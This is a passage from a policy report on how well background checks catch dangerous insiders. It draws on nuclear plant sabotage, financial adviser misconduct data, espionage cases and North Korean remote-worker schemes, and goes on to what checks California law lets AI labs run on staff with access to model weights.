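The NRC Office of the Inspector General also found gaps in the background investigation. Many former employers confirmed only an applicant's dates of employment because they feared lawsuits. The rules didn't require a question about foreign travel on the personal history questionnaire. Adding one would take little effort, but it isn't clear that it would have stopped Mobley, and most people who travel abroad aren't dangerous.

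Mobley isn't known to have damaged anything, so it is debatable whether his case counts as a failure of vetting. But it is good evidence that a worker can meet every requirement at six plants while only his friends at work know the most worrying facts about him.

### Doel 4 and the military's cases

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, one meant for draining the steam turbine's lubricating oil quickly in a fire. About 65,000 liters drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, and the plant shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but the damage kept the reactor offline until the end of the year. The first repair estimate was €30 million, and a later one was more than €100 million.

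Belgian regulators soon suspected that a worker had caused the shutdown of the Doel 4 nuclear reactor, World Nuclear News reported in *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). Investigators looked into terrorism but had not identified anyone after seven years. In The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*, prosecutors say the culprit must be an employee or subcontractor of the operator, Engie, with access to the technical area, and police say others may have helped.

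Belgium has its own vetting rules, so the case isn't evidence of how well the American ones work. But any vetting system would have the same trouble, because vetting limits who can enter a room and can't show which of those people turned a lever. To find that out, a plant needs cameras, entry logs or a rule that nobody works alone near important equipment. An AI lab would face the same problem if its model weights leaked and 60 vetted people could have copied them.

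The US military has its own screening program for people who handle nuclear weapons, and it has also missed dangerous people. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes research from 1991 on a submarine base in Washington State, where just over a fifth of the roughly 5,000 people serving had passed the program. In one year, people who had passed were involved in four cases of deadly violence: a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. Without the rate among the other 4,000 people, these cases don't show whether the screening reduced the danger, though four among roughly 1,000 seems like a lot.

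Successes are even harder to document. Schouten thinks a federal program for detecting insider threats probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was planning mass violence. Crediting the program is an inference, but regulated private vetting mostly lacks even this kind of evidence that it works.

### Financial advisers who offend again

Finance has much better data than nuclear power, because misconduct is common enough to count and FINRA publishes much of it on BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the site to follow about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. It counts six of BrokerCheck's 23 disclosure types as misconduct, including final criminal and regulatory cases, departures after allegations, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award. About 7.3 percent of advisers had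 at least one of these disclosures, and about 0.6 percent had a new one in a given year. The median settlement was $40,000.

Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had two or more entries. The researchers had observed these advisers for an average of 3.6 years after the first entry. At a rate of 0.6 percent a year, only about 2 percent would have had a second entry by chance in that time.

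In a given year, an adviser with a record was about five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new entry. The difference held among people at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so riskier products at some firms don't fully explain it. The chance of a new entry fell from 11 percent in the first year after an offense to about 4 percent in the fifth and 1.5 percent in the ninth, which was still more than twice the average. This gives some support to rules that look back further than seven years, although most of these entries were not convictions.

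Egan and colleagues then looked at what happened to advisers' jobs in the following year:

| | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, found a new job in the industry within a year | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Individual firms were fairly strict, since about half of the offending advisers left their jobs. But other firms hired many of them, so nearly three-quarters of the offenders were still in the industry a year later. Their new firms tended to pay less and employ more advisers with misconduct records.

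The study counts only reported misconduct, and some firms may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more. Results were similar under a stricter definition limited to clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorized activity. The larger problem for vetting programs is that these advisers mostly harmed customers. About a quarter of the disputes involved unsuitable investments, and only about 7 percent alleged fraud. Someone who sells a retired couple the wrong annuity may not be the kind of person who would steal from an employer.

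### Whether an old criminal record predicts anything

*Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* (Law and Mills, 2019) tested the fingerprint check's main assumption. It found that advisers who had criminal records before they entered the business drew more customer complaints than other advisers, and that these complaints were more likely to end in settlements above $100,000. In a summary of the study, Law and Mills put the increase at over 30 percent.

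This is useful evidence that a criminal record helps predict later conduct, but the effect is modest. If 7 in 100 advisers without a record draw a complaint, a 30 percent increase means that about 9 in 100 advisers with a record do. The study also covers only people whom firms had hired and regulators had admitted. People with the most serious recent convictions never became advisers, and they might have done worse.

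A clean record is not very reassuring either. Law and Mills cite earlier studies in which between 39 and 78 percent of white-collar offenders had a previous arrest or other record, depending on the sample. The other 22 to 61 percent had none, so a fingerprint check before their crimes would have found nothing.

### Moving from brokerage to insurance

Some advisers who leave brokerage stay in finance. In the United States, each state licenses insurance agents, who can sell some products that resemble investments, such as annuities. Many brokers also hold an insurance license. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, matched BrokerCheck with records of about 2.3 million insurance agents to see where brokers went.

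FINRA barred one broker in 2008 for allegedly sending clients false account statements after losing their money. In 2010 the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and effectively barred him too. In 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance license in Florida. He had held an insurance license since 1978, so he hadn't needed to persuade a new regulator to accept him.

In the year after serious misconduct, brokers who were also insurance agents were almost 36 percentage points more likely than usual to give up their FINRA registration, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for brokers without a second license.

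Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92 percent held licenses to sell annuities, while fewer than 15 percent could sell products such as home insurance, where they could do less damage. In Texas, the one state with usable data, agents with a misconduct record were more than twelve times as likely as the average agent to have new misconduct in a given year, though their absolute risk was still low, at a little over 1 percent. Former brokers with clean records did better than other agents, so the added risk came from people with misconduct records rather than from former brokers in general.

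FINRA's own attempt to remove risky brokers had a similar result. In 2018 it proposed extra scrutiny for firms that wanted to hire brokers whose records showed a criminal case or several costly disputes or penalties. In 2019 it proposed a rule that could require firms employing many such people to set aside money for customers' claims. About 4,060 brokers met the definition of high risk. Firms began dismissing them before the rules were final, and many left brokerage. According to Honigsberg and colleagues, 98 percent of those who left were still licensed to sell insurance.

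That last figure may be somewhat too high. The insurance records listed only people with a current license, so a broker who had given up both licenses might not show up as a former insurance agent. Still, the exact percentage doesn't change the main finding that FINRA could push people out of the part of finance it oversees but had no power over their insurance licenses.

### Why a shared record hasn't kept them out

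CRD is about as complete as a shared employment record can be. Repeat offenders remain in the industry mainly because most CRD entries don't bar anyone from being hired. At the rate Egan and colleagues found, nearly 4,000 advisers have new misconduct each year, while FINRA suspended or barred only about 700 people in 2015. In most other cases, the next firm decides whether to hire the adviser.

Firms differ in how willing they are to hire advisers with misconduct records. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer had such a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. (Oppenheimer said it had since made significant changes to its leadership and advisers.) The firms that hired more of these advisers were also less likely to fire people for new misconduct, so an adviser with a bad record had good reason to apply to them.

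A firm may knowingly hire an adviser with a record of misconduct because it earns commissions when the adviser sells aggressively, while the customer bears much of the loss if the investment does badly. Customers could use BrokerCheck to avoid such advisers, but many don't know it exists. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors and in counties with older and less educated populations.

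The record is also incomplete. According to Honigsberg and Jacob, brokers try to erase about 12 percent of the misconduct allegations that customers and firms report, and arbitrators often let them. And the record covers only part of finance. When Honigsberg and colleagues asked state insurance regulators for data on agents' misconduct, most declined, often because the information was confidential or the state didn't track it.

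Disclosure affects hiring, but not by much. Egan and colleagues compared similar advisers who had left their firms and found that those with recent misconduct were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to find a new job in the industry. Firms reacted much more strongly when FINRA proposed to make hiring a risky broker expensive, which suggests that a record works best when ignoring it costs the employer money.

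PADS has a stronger effect than CRD because even a lenient plant can't simply overlook a denial. But it shares CRD's other weakness, since a refinery or chemical plant can't use it to check whether a nuclear plant has rejected an applicant.

For AI labs, this is an argument against a register that only prompts questions, because some labs might ignore the answers. A lab has better incentives than a brokerage in one way, because hiring a thief puts its own model weights at risk. But a lab that is behind its rivals might be glad to hire a researcher who had taken their secrets, just as some brokerages are willing to hire an aggressive seller. If the labs don't want an automatic bar, they could require any lab that hires someone with a confirmed finding against them to record why, and let an outside auditor read the explanation.

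### The people who never apply

Defenders of vetting can reply that the visible failures all involve people who passed, and that most of the benefit comes from deterring others from applying. For example, a thief might have taken a back-office job at a brokerage if he hadn't been worried about the FBI seeing his fingerprints. The SEC makes this argument for its own rule.

Counting the disqualified people who got in can't show how many were deterred from applying. But the deterrence argument fits any result, because a firm can say its checks are catching disqualified people if they find many and deterring them if they find hardly any. J.P. Morgan and Citigroup found few disqualified people among the staff they had failed to screen properly. Deterrence would explain that, but so would a lack of interest in back-office bank jobs among felons.

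Vetting does not deter everyone, since some applicants to nuclear plants still fail the drug test. Deterrence probably works best on people who have something for a check to find. Someone with a clean record has little reason to stay away, whether they already intend to steal or haven't yet thought of it.

The argument also does not explain the evidence on repeat offenders. Those advisers did apply for new jobs, with their misconduct on a record that every firm could read, and many were hired.

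A large employer could directly measure how well the fingerprint check deters people with disqualifying convictions from applying. It could mention the check prominently in a random half of its job advertisements and only later in the hiring process for the rest. Everyone would go through the same check before starting, so the experiment wouldn't make the employer less safe. If each version attracted 10,000 applicants, and 100 of those who answered the ordinary advertisement had disqualifying convictions but only 70 of those who answered the other one did, the difference would probably not be luck. The true effect could be larger, because some applicants would already know about the check.

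The 2022 change to Section 19 lets banks hire people whom the old law would have barred. Banks could test whether these people were dangerous by comparing them with others hired for the same jobs at the same time. If one ordinary employee in 1,000 steals each year, about 10 of every 10,000 newly eligible employees would steal each year at the same rate, and about 20 at twice that rate. Banks will presumably choose the most promising applicants, so a good result wouldn't prove that everyone the old law barred was safe.

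With suitable privacy protections, researchers could use PADS to identify people whom nuclear plants denied access, then compare their later criminal records with those of applicants who had similar files but gained access. They would have to allow for the effect of the denial itself, since losing a well-paid job can lead to debt and other trouble.

None of these studies would find enough saboteurs or spies to count. For those, the best an employer can do is test whether its screeners notice problems in the files they review. It could mix real files with invented ones that contain problems, such as an unlisted job, a reference who doesn't exist or a dismissal for copying documents. If the screeners missed 12 of 40 planted problems, their measured miss rate would be 30 percent, and the employer would know which kinds they had missed.

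## Whether the checks can find an insider recruited by a state

Testing screeners with invented files can show whether they read carefully, but not whether a careful screener would recognize a state-recruited insider, an employee or contractor who uses legitimate access on behalf of a foreign government. That person's real file may contain no problems, because a government choosing someone to place inside a company will prefer a candidate with no arrests, no debts and good references.

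### Three ways in

A foreign government could get a person inside an AI lab as:

- a planted applicant, who applies under their own name but already works for the government
- a later recruit, whom the lab hires in good faith and who starts helping the government afterwards
- an impostor, who gets the job under a false or stolen identity

Cuba planted applicants in the US government. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University recruited Ana Montes for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 the two women traveled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes reported to the Cubans for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba.

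Gregg Bergersen was a weapons analyst at the Pentagon when he met Tai Shen Kuo at a party in 2006. Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, was secretly collecting information for a contact in the Chinese government. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for his trips to Las Vegas and his gambling, and promised him a part in a future consulting firm. Bergersen believed the secrets he handed over were going to Taiwan, so a recruit may not know which government he is working for.

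North Korea has used impostors, who take remote jobs at American companies under stolen American identities.

| Check at hiring | Planted applicant | Later recruit | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Finds past arrests, which a careful government will avoid | Comes too early | Finds the impostor's own record only if the FBI has their prints |
| Credit report | Rarely useful | May show debts that a recruiter could exploit | May not fit the life the applicant describes |
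| Past employers and references | Usually confirm a real career | Usually confirm a real career | May describe a different person |
| Proof of identity in person | Confirms a true identity | Confirms a true identity | Has the best chance of exposing the fraud |
| Questions about outside work and foreign funding | May catch a lie | Useful mainly if the lab repeats them | Rarely useful |

### What data on caught spies show

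Herbig prepared the study for PERSEREC, a Pentagon research group. It covers 209 Americans linked to espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015, including some who leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws. Herbig worked mainly from published accounts, so the study leaves out spies nobody caught. About two-thirds of the 209 held a security clearance when they began, which makes them a poor match for the staff of an AI lab. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 55 percent held one.

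A check at hiring would have come years too early for most of these people. About 138 of the 209 had already passed a government investigation when they began spying, although a few, like Montes, may have agreed to spy before they had a clearance. Half of those who began in 1990 or later were at least 40 when they started. Of the 66 in that group for whom Herbig could classify how the spying began, 39 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 11, and a foreign intelligence service recruited 16.

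Clearance investigations include a criminal record search, so officials had already looked at these people's records, including any arrests, and found nothing they considered bad enough to refuse access. An employer running the same search would probably have learned no more.

Evidence on debt is mixed. Herbig found reports that 68 of the 209, about a third, had debt trouble in the six months before they began spying. But *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) found that financial problems were among the least common warning signs. It was also written for PERSEREC and covers 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 of offenses connected with taking Defense Department material. It compared each person's conduct before arrest with the government's guidelines for granting clearances. The most common signs involved foreign influence,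 foreign preference, personal conduct and mishandling of protected information. Criminal conduct ranked between the most and least common signs.

Both studies found that money was the most common motive, but a person can want money without having missed a payment. The studies also measured different things, and both relied on public sources that often omit a person's finances. Neither reports how many honest colleagues were in debt, which an employer would need to know before treating debt as a warning sign. Someone who fell into debt just before they began spying might also not have been in debt when the employer ran a credit check.

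The findings on foreign influence have a different weakness. They cover conduct before arrest, which includes conduct during the crime. Anyone passing secrets to a foreign government has a foreign contact, but that contact may have begun long after the person was hired.

It is easier to establish when someone came to have foreign relatives, and spies have them fairly often. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's most recent group, 31 had relatives abroad. In *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer analyzed 148 cases from 1945 through 1998 and found foreign relatives in 39 percent of them. Among the 30 people recruited by foreign intelligence, 70 percent had foreign relatives. Fischer wrote that they were much less common among people with clearances in general. But the relative played no role in most of the recruitments, and in most cases came from or lived in a friendly country.

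A wider count suggests that foreign birth reveals little about an individual. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, put the yearly odds that a person was identified as a spy from 1990 through 2019 at 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for the foreign-born. The second rate is about six times the first. Even at the higher rate, a lab with 300 foreign-born staff would expect one identified spy in about 7,300 years. The real risk at a lab is surely much higher because foreign governments want its secrets, and those secrets contribute far more to the risk than where its staff were born.

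All these figures probably undercount the people a lab should worry about most. Fischer found that the authorities stopped almost 40 percent of volunteers before they passed anything, but only 7 percent of recruits. A trained recruit with a patient handler is less likely to be caught, and so less likely to be in the data. Thefts from companies are also easy to miss. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Lyons (2026) said the Justice Department brings only 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year against thousands of incidents, though he didn't explain where the larger number came from. Lyons is a former CIA officer who runs a group that helps companies counter such theft.

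The data also leave out anyone screeners rejected before they could spy. The data can therefore show that many spies passed the checks, but not how many would-be spies failed them.

### The TVA manager

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs nuclear plants under the same vetting rules as private companies. One of its senior managers helped a Chinese state-owned company.

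The case came to light through the prosecution of Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and consultant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) alleged that Ho recruited American experts at the direction of China General Nuclear Power Company, without the permission that US law requires for such work. The Department of Justice later announced that Ho had pleaded guilty to violating the Atomic Energy Act, and Courthouse News reported that a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison.

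The indictment doesn't name the TVA manager. The Associated Press' *Ex-TVA manager says he passed nuclear information to China* identified him as Ching Ning Guey, who had agreed to plead guilty. UPI's *Former Nuclear Power Plant Employee Admits To Selling Secrets To China* reported that his case had been sealed for more than a year and that he cooperated against Ho. Guey's offense was helping to develop nuclear material abroad without authorization, not espionage, despite UPI's headline.

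According to the indictment, the manager met Ho in the early 1990s through an association of Chinese American nuclear engineers. In 2004, while he worked for Florida Power & Light, he gave Ho information about the length of plant outages and spent several days advising a nuclear plant in China. TVA hired him in April 2010. In November 2013 he went to China again and handed over three technical reports that he could get only because TVA belonged to the research institute that published them. Ho later mailed him a check for $15,555.20 for his work in 2013 and 2014.

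Nothing in the indictment suggests that he had been arrested or was in debt when TVA hired him. If he needed unescorted access, the required employment check would have gone back only three years, to April 2007, and missed his 2004 trip. Florida Power & Light could truthfully have confirmed his long career there.

A question about paid or unpaid work for foreign companies would have covered the 2004 trip. He might have lied, but if TVA later learned the truth, it could have acted on a specific false answer. The case also shows that the three ways in can overlap. He had allegedly helped a Chinese state company before he joined TVA, but the indictment doesn't allege that anyone sent him to TVA.

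### Linwei Ding and the OpenAI engineer

A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Lyons testified that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, including designs for Google's sixth-generation AI chip, and that he pitched them to investors in China as his own company's advantage.

Under US law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organization tied to one. The government need not have recruited the thief or told him what to take. Ding's conviction therefore shows more than ordinary theft for profit, but it doesn't show that a state recruited him. He wanted to build a business. Lyons treats the case as the product of a Chinese system that rewards such thefts. That may be right, but it wouldn't show that anyone ordered this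 one.

Prosecutors said that Google hired Ding in 2019 and that he began copying files in 2022. Lyons mentions no earlier arrest or debt. Even if Google had run every check a nuclear plant does, it would have finished them about three years before the first theft. His outside business was a much better warning sign, since he was describing it to investors while Google thought he worked only there.

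The OpenAI case is newer, and no court has decided it. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an engineer at the company with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company found a recorder on September 30 wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

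The engineer is a Saudi national, which the Attorney General mentioned in a statement about the arrest. But Tucker reports no allegation that Saudi Arabia or any other government directed him, and the complaint doesn't explain what he wanted to do with any recordings. A person might bug a meeting to trade shares, help a competitor, act on a grudge or serve a government, and nationality doesn't show which of these was the motive.

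Tucker doesn't report an earlier arrest or money trouble either. If the accused man had lived mostly outside the United States, an FBI search would have covered little of his past. The evidence in the complaint comes from what he allegedly did at work. Cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He also allegedly used a company software tool to ask about meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. After the discovery, the company put a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television.

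| Case | Legal status | Link to a foreign state | What a criminal or credit search would probably have shown at hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA manager | Pleaded guilty | Helped a state-owned company | No known arrest or debt |
| Ding | Convicted by a jury | Theft intended or known to benefit a foreign state, but no proof that one recruited him | No known arrest or debt |
| OpenAI engineer | Charged | None alleged in Tucker's report | No known arrest or debt |

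These three cases became public because the employers had hired the people involved, so they can't show how often background checks succeed. They do show that the most useful facts were about outside work, foreign travel and behavior in the office, none of which is in an FBI record or a credit report.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korea's government earns money by placing skilled computer workers in remote jobs under false identities. Many do the work they are paid for and send most of their wages home, but some also steal. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers had copied companies' code and threatened to release it unless the companies paid.

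These workers often rely on helpers in the United States. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced an Arizona woman to 102 months in prison for her part in one such scheme. She had kept company laptops at her home so that workers controlling them from abroad appeared to be in the country. The Justice Department said the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached more than 300 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

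A background check can make a stolen identity more convincing. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains people in computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he was using the stolen identity of a real American with a clean record. The company noticed only when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software. It said he had not gained access to any of its data.

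A criminal or credit search on a name returns the record of the person it belongs to, even if the applicant has stolen that name. Fingerprints help only if the FBI already has prints to compare them with. The most useful part of a fingerprint check may be that the applicant must appear in person, because a worker in North Korea or China can't go to a collection site in California.

But he can pay someone else to go. A lab could make this much harder by photographing new employees when they give their fingerprints, comparing the photograph with the person in the video interviews, and handing over the laptop in person. It could also require regular days in the office for anyone who can reach research secrets or model weights. An impostor would then need a stand-in who could discuss the work with colleagues, and someone able to do that could apply for the job directly.

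### False alarms among 600 staff

In the hypothetical lab, 600 people have sensitive access. Suppose two of them are state-recruited insiders, and a background check flags 25 percent of such insiders and 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the check flags 0.5 insiders and about 30 honest people. It has a 44 percent chance of flagging at least one insider.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI labs, so the table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In the last row, the 70 percent comes from Fischer's figure for people recruited by foreign intelligence, and half of the lab's honest staff are assumed to have relatives abroad.

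| Assumption | Insiders flagged | Honest people flagged | Odds that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 30 | 1 in 61 |
| The check flags half of insiders | 1.0 | 30 | 1 in 31 |
| The check flags only 1 percent of honest people | 0.5 | 6 | 1 in 13 |
| The lab has ten insiders | 2.5 | 30 | 1 in 13 |
| Insiders look like everyone else | 0.1 | 30 | 1 in 300 |
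| The lab flags everyone with relatives abroad | 1.4 | 299 | 1 in 215 |

A check for foreign relatives would flag two insiders in the table, more than any other check, but it would also put half the lab under suspicion. A list of 300 names would hardly narrow the security team's search, and the check would insult many of the people whose help the team needs.

The row in which insiders look like everyone else may be the most accurate for planted applicants, since a government can choose someone with an ordinary record. The starting example is more plausible for staff who have visible money problems and are recruited after they join the lab. If the lab has no insiders, which is quite possible, every flag is a false alarm.

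A clean result is also weak evidence that someone is not an insider. In the starting example, each person in the group has a 1 in 300 chance of being an insider before the check, and about a 1 in 380 chance after passing it. A lab that relaxed its technical controls because everyone had passed would probably be less safe than one that had never run the check.

False alarms matter less if a flag only leads to a closer look. If each look takes a security officer five hours, 30 flags take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's time. A lab guarding something as valuable as model weights could reasonably spend that time. If it instead rejected all 30 people, it would lose about 30 good employees and remove, on average, half an insider.

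### What screening can still do

Ordinary checks can find a few of the people who are easier to recruit. Bergersen blamed gambling and alcohol addictions for his crime. A credit report might have shown the effects of the gambling, and a supervisor who knew could have offered him help or moved him to work with fewer secrets. A third of the spies in Herbig's study reportedly had debt trouble, so this isn't a trivial benefit. But the employer has to act carefully, because a harsh response could make a resentful employee easier to recruit.

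Screening also forces foreign governments to spend time and effort. Cuba smuggled Montes across Europe and prepared her for a polygraph. It told another agent, Kendall Myers, to look for a job with access to secrets, but he didn't get a State Department post with a clearance until 1985, about seven years after he began working for Cuba. Both eventually got through screening, but even a two-year delay could help an AI lab, because the model a planted applicant hoped to steal might be out of date by then.

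Cost alone may not deter a government. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) quotes an email in which Ho wrote, "They said budget is no issue." Suppose a check stops a quarter of planted applicants, and a government sends four. On average three will pass, and the chance of stopping all four is less than 0.5 percent. The government would still need the lab to hire them for the right jobs, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the background check.

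Deterrence may work better on the individual. A student may refuse a foreign official's request to apply to a lab if the application requires signed answers about foreign funding and a lie could lead to dismissal or, in some circumstances, prosecution. As with other kinds of vetting, nobody can count the people who refuse for this reason.

If screening does make planted applicants and impostors less useful, governments will rely more on recruiting people who are already employees. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that made software for wind turbines, lost its source code this way. Lyons testified that in 2011 the company's largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, recruited an American Superconductor employee to hand the code over. A US court convicted Sinovel and fined it $59 million, but by then American Superconductor had lost more than $1 billion in market value.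 Lyons calls Sinovel state-backed, but that doesn't by itself mean the Chinese government ordered the theft. Whoever ordered it, a check at hiring couldn't have found a recruitment that hadn't happened yet.

### Signals that would add more

Evidence of undisclosed outside work would be more useful than most of what a standard background check collects. Outside work includes a second job, paid advice, a board seat, a stake in a start-up, and membership in a foreign talent program, which pays researchers to bring their knowledge to another country. Honest employees have outside work too, so the warning sign is the failure to disclose it. Reporting a consulting job gives the lab a chance to judge the conflict of interest, and an employee who hides the job instead has lied about something the lab can check.

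One follow-up question might have raised suspicions about James Fondren, another of Kuo's sources. After retiring from the Air Force, Fondren started a consulting business whose only client was Kuo. Kuo paid him $800 to $1,500 for each paper and passed the papers to the Chinese contact. In 2001 Fondren took a government job and regained his Top Secret clearance, and he kept writing the papers. An investigator who asked who his clients were, and then what they did with his papers, would have had good reason to look further. A court later convicted him of passing classified information to an agent of a foreign government.

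Lyons argues that companies can't see such ties, since US law doesn't make foreign organizations disclose their state backing or a new employee's second salary. He is right that no database lists these ties, but a lab can ask the employee, and some outside work leaves public traces. Company registers may list directors, conference programs list speakers, patents name inventors, and research papers often name their funders. A search for Ding's company might have found him presenting it.

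Travel and gifts are also worth asking about. Ho and the Chinese company arranged trips to China and payments for the American experts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee (2017). A lab has a legitimate interest in knowing who paid for a trip on which an employee gave technical advice, though it doesn't need to know where its staff spend their holidays.

Self-reporting depends on employees telling the truth. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command, had to disclose his contacts with foreigners, but he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student, gave her classified information, and changed her name on the form to a man's. Prosecutors didn't charge the woman, and Bishop's conviction doesn't establish that China's government sent her.

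Outside activities were among the least common warning signs that Jaros and colleagues found in the Defense Department cases, which is a reason for caution. Perhaps few of those people had a business on the side, or the public sources didn't mention it. Engineers at AI labs have more chances to join start-ups and advise companies, so the signal could be stronger there. It would also produce more false alarms, because many honest engineers do these things too.

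Suppose that asking about outside work and checking the answers flags half of insiders and 2 percent of honest people. Among the 600 staff, this would flag one insider and 12 honest people on average, while the background check would flag half an insider and 30 honest people. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, investigating only people flagged by both would find a quarter of an insider on average and involve fewer than one honest person. Investigating anyone flagged by either would find 1.25 insiders and involve 41 honest people. A lab that treats a flag as a reason to ask questions should choose the second approach.

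A lab should ask everyone the same questions. Two-thirds of Herbig's most recent group were born in the United States, so examining only foreign-born staff would miss most people like them. Employment law also limits what a lab may ask about foreign ties and how it may use the answers.

Labs need to repeat their checks because a state may recruit people after they are hired. A lab could ask about outside work every year and whenever someone moves into a more sensitive job, then compare the answers with public records and the person's earlier statements. Some form of behavioral observation by coworkers can also help. In 32 of the 83 Defense Department cases, people had noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest.

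None of these checks would reliably find a disciplined insider who takes no money, has no outside job and tells nobody. Kendall Myers and his wife spied for Cuba for three decades out of conviction, without pay, and he often memorized documents at work so he had nothing to carry out. Limiting what each employee can access would protect a lab from someone like that more than looking into the employee's past.

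## What the law lets AI labs check today

Nuclear plants and brokerages run many of their checks because federal rules require them to. An AI lab vets its staff by choice, so it must follow ordinary employment and privacy law. Most of the largest US labs are based in California, where that law is strict.

### What the labs do now

Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The company has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and puts its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval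 to visit.

Anthropic also told investors in an SEC filing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. The company warned in the same filing that governments and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

AI labs have rapidly increased their hiring of counterintelligence specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The labs are spending money on the problem, but the figures don't show how well they screen people, since a counterintelligence specialist may study foreign hackers and never review applicants.

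OpenAI employees had complained about its internal security for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five unnamed sources. The sources said most of the company's code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

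If the complaints are accurate, many more people than job titles suggest could learn OpenAI's research secrets, and all of them would belong in the sensitive tier. According to the same story, a member of the Saudi royal family often communicated with the engineer charged over the hidden recorder and wanted him to join an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. That doesn't prove that a government directed him, but a yearly question about outside job offers and foreign contacts might have revealed the relationship.

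The labs have published only limited promises about insiders. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy left "sophisticated insiders" out of the threats its security standard was meant to stop, though the company has since rewritten the policy. None of this reporting covers which background checks each lab runs, which jobs they apply to, how often the lab repeats them or how many applicants it turns down.

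### Check by check

The table assumes a private employer in California with no federal rule requiring it to vet anyone.

| Check | Main laws | Can a lab do it? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprint search | Federal rules on FBI records, California Labor Code | No |
| Commercial criminal search | Fair Credit Reporting Act, ICRAA, Fair Chance Act | Yes, after a conditional job offer |
| Credit report | Fair Credit Reporting Act, California Labor Code | Only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
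| Psychological test | Americans with Disabilities Act, state disability and privacy law | Yes, after a conditional offer, if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it |
| Drug test | State constitution, state cannabis law | Usually for applicants, rarely at random |
| Citizenship or birthplace as a reason to refuse | Civil Rights Act, Immigration and Nationality Act, state law | Generally no, unless another law requires it |
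| Questions about foreign work, funding and contacts | The same discrimination laws | Yes, if the lab asks everyone in the same job |

### Criminal records

No law authorizes the FBI to give its records to AI labs, and California bars the obvious workarounds. The state's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor for an employer to ask applicants for a copy of their own state criminal record. Section 1051 of the Labor Code makes it a misdemeanor to require an applicant's fingerprints or photograph to pass them to a third party, if this could harm the applicant. A lab can still take fingerprints for its own door locks, or photograph new employees to compare them with the people in their video interviews, as long as it doesn't share the results.

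A lab can buy a criminal search from a screening company. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs such reports nationwide. California adds its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which governs background reports bought from third parties, and the Fair Chance Act, which limits how employers use convictions. Together they produce this sequence:

1. The lab makes a conditional job offer. It can't ask about convictions before then.
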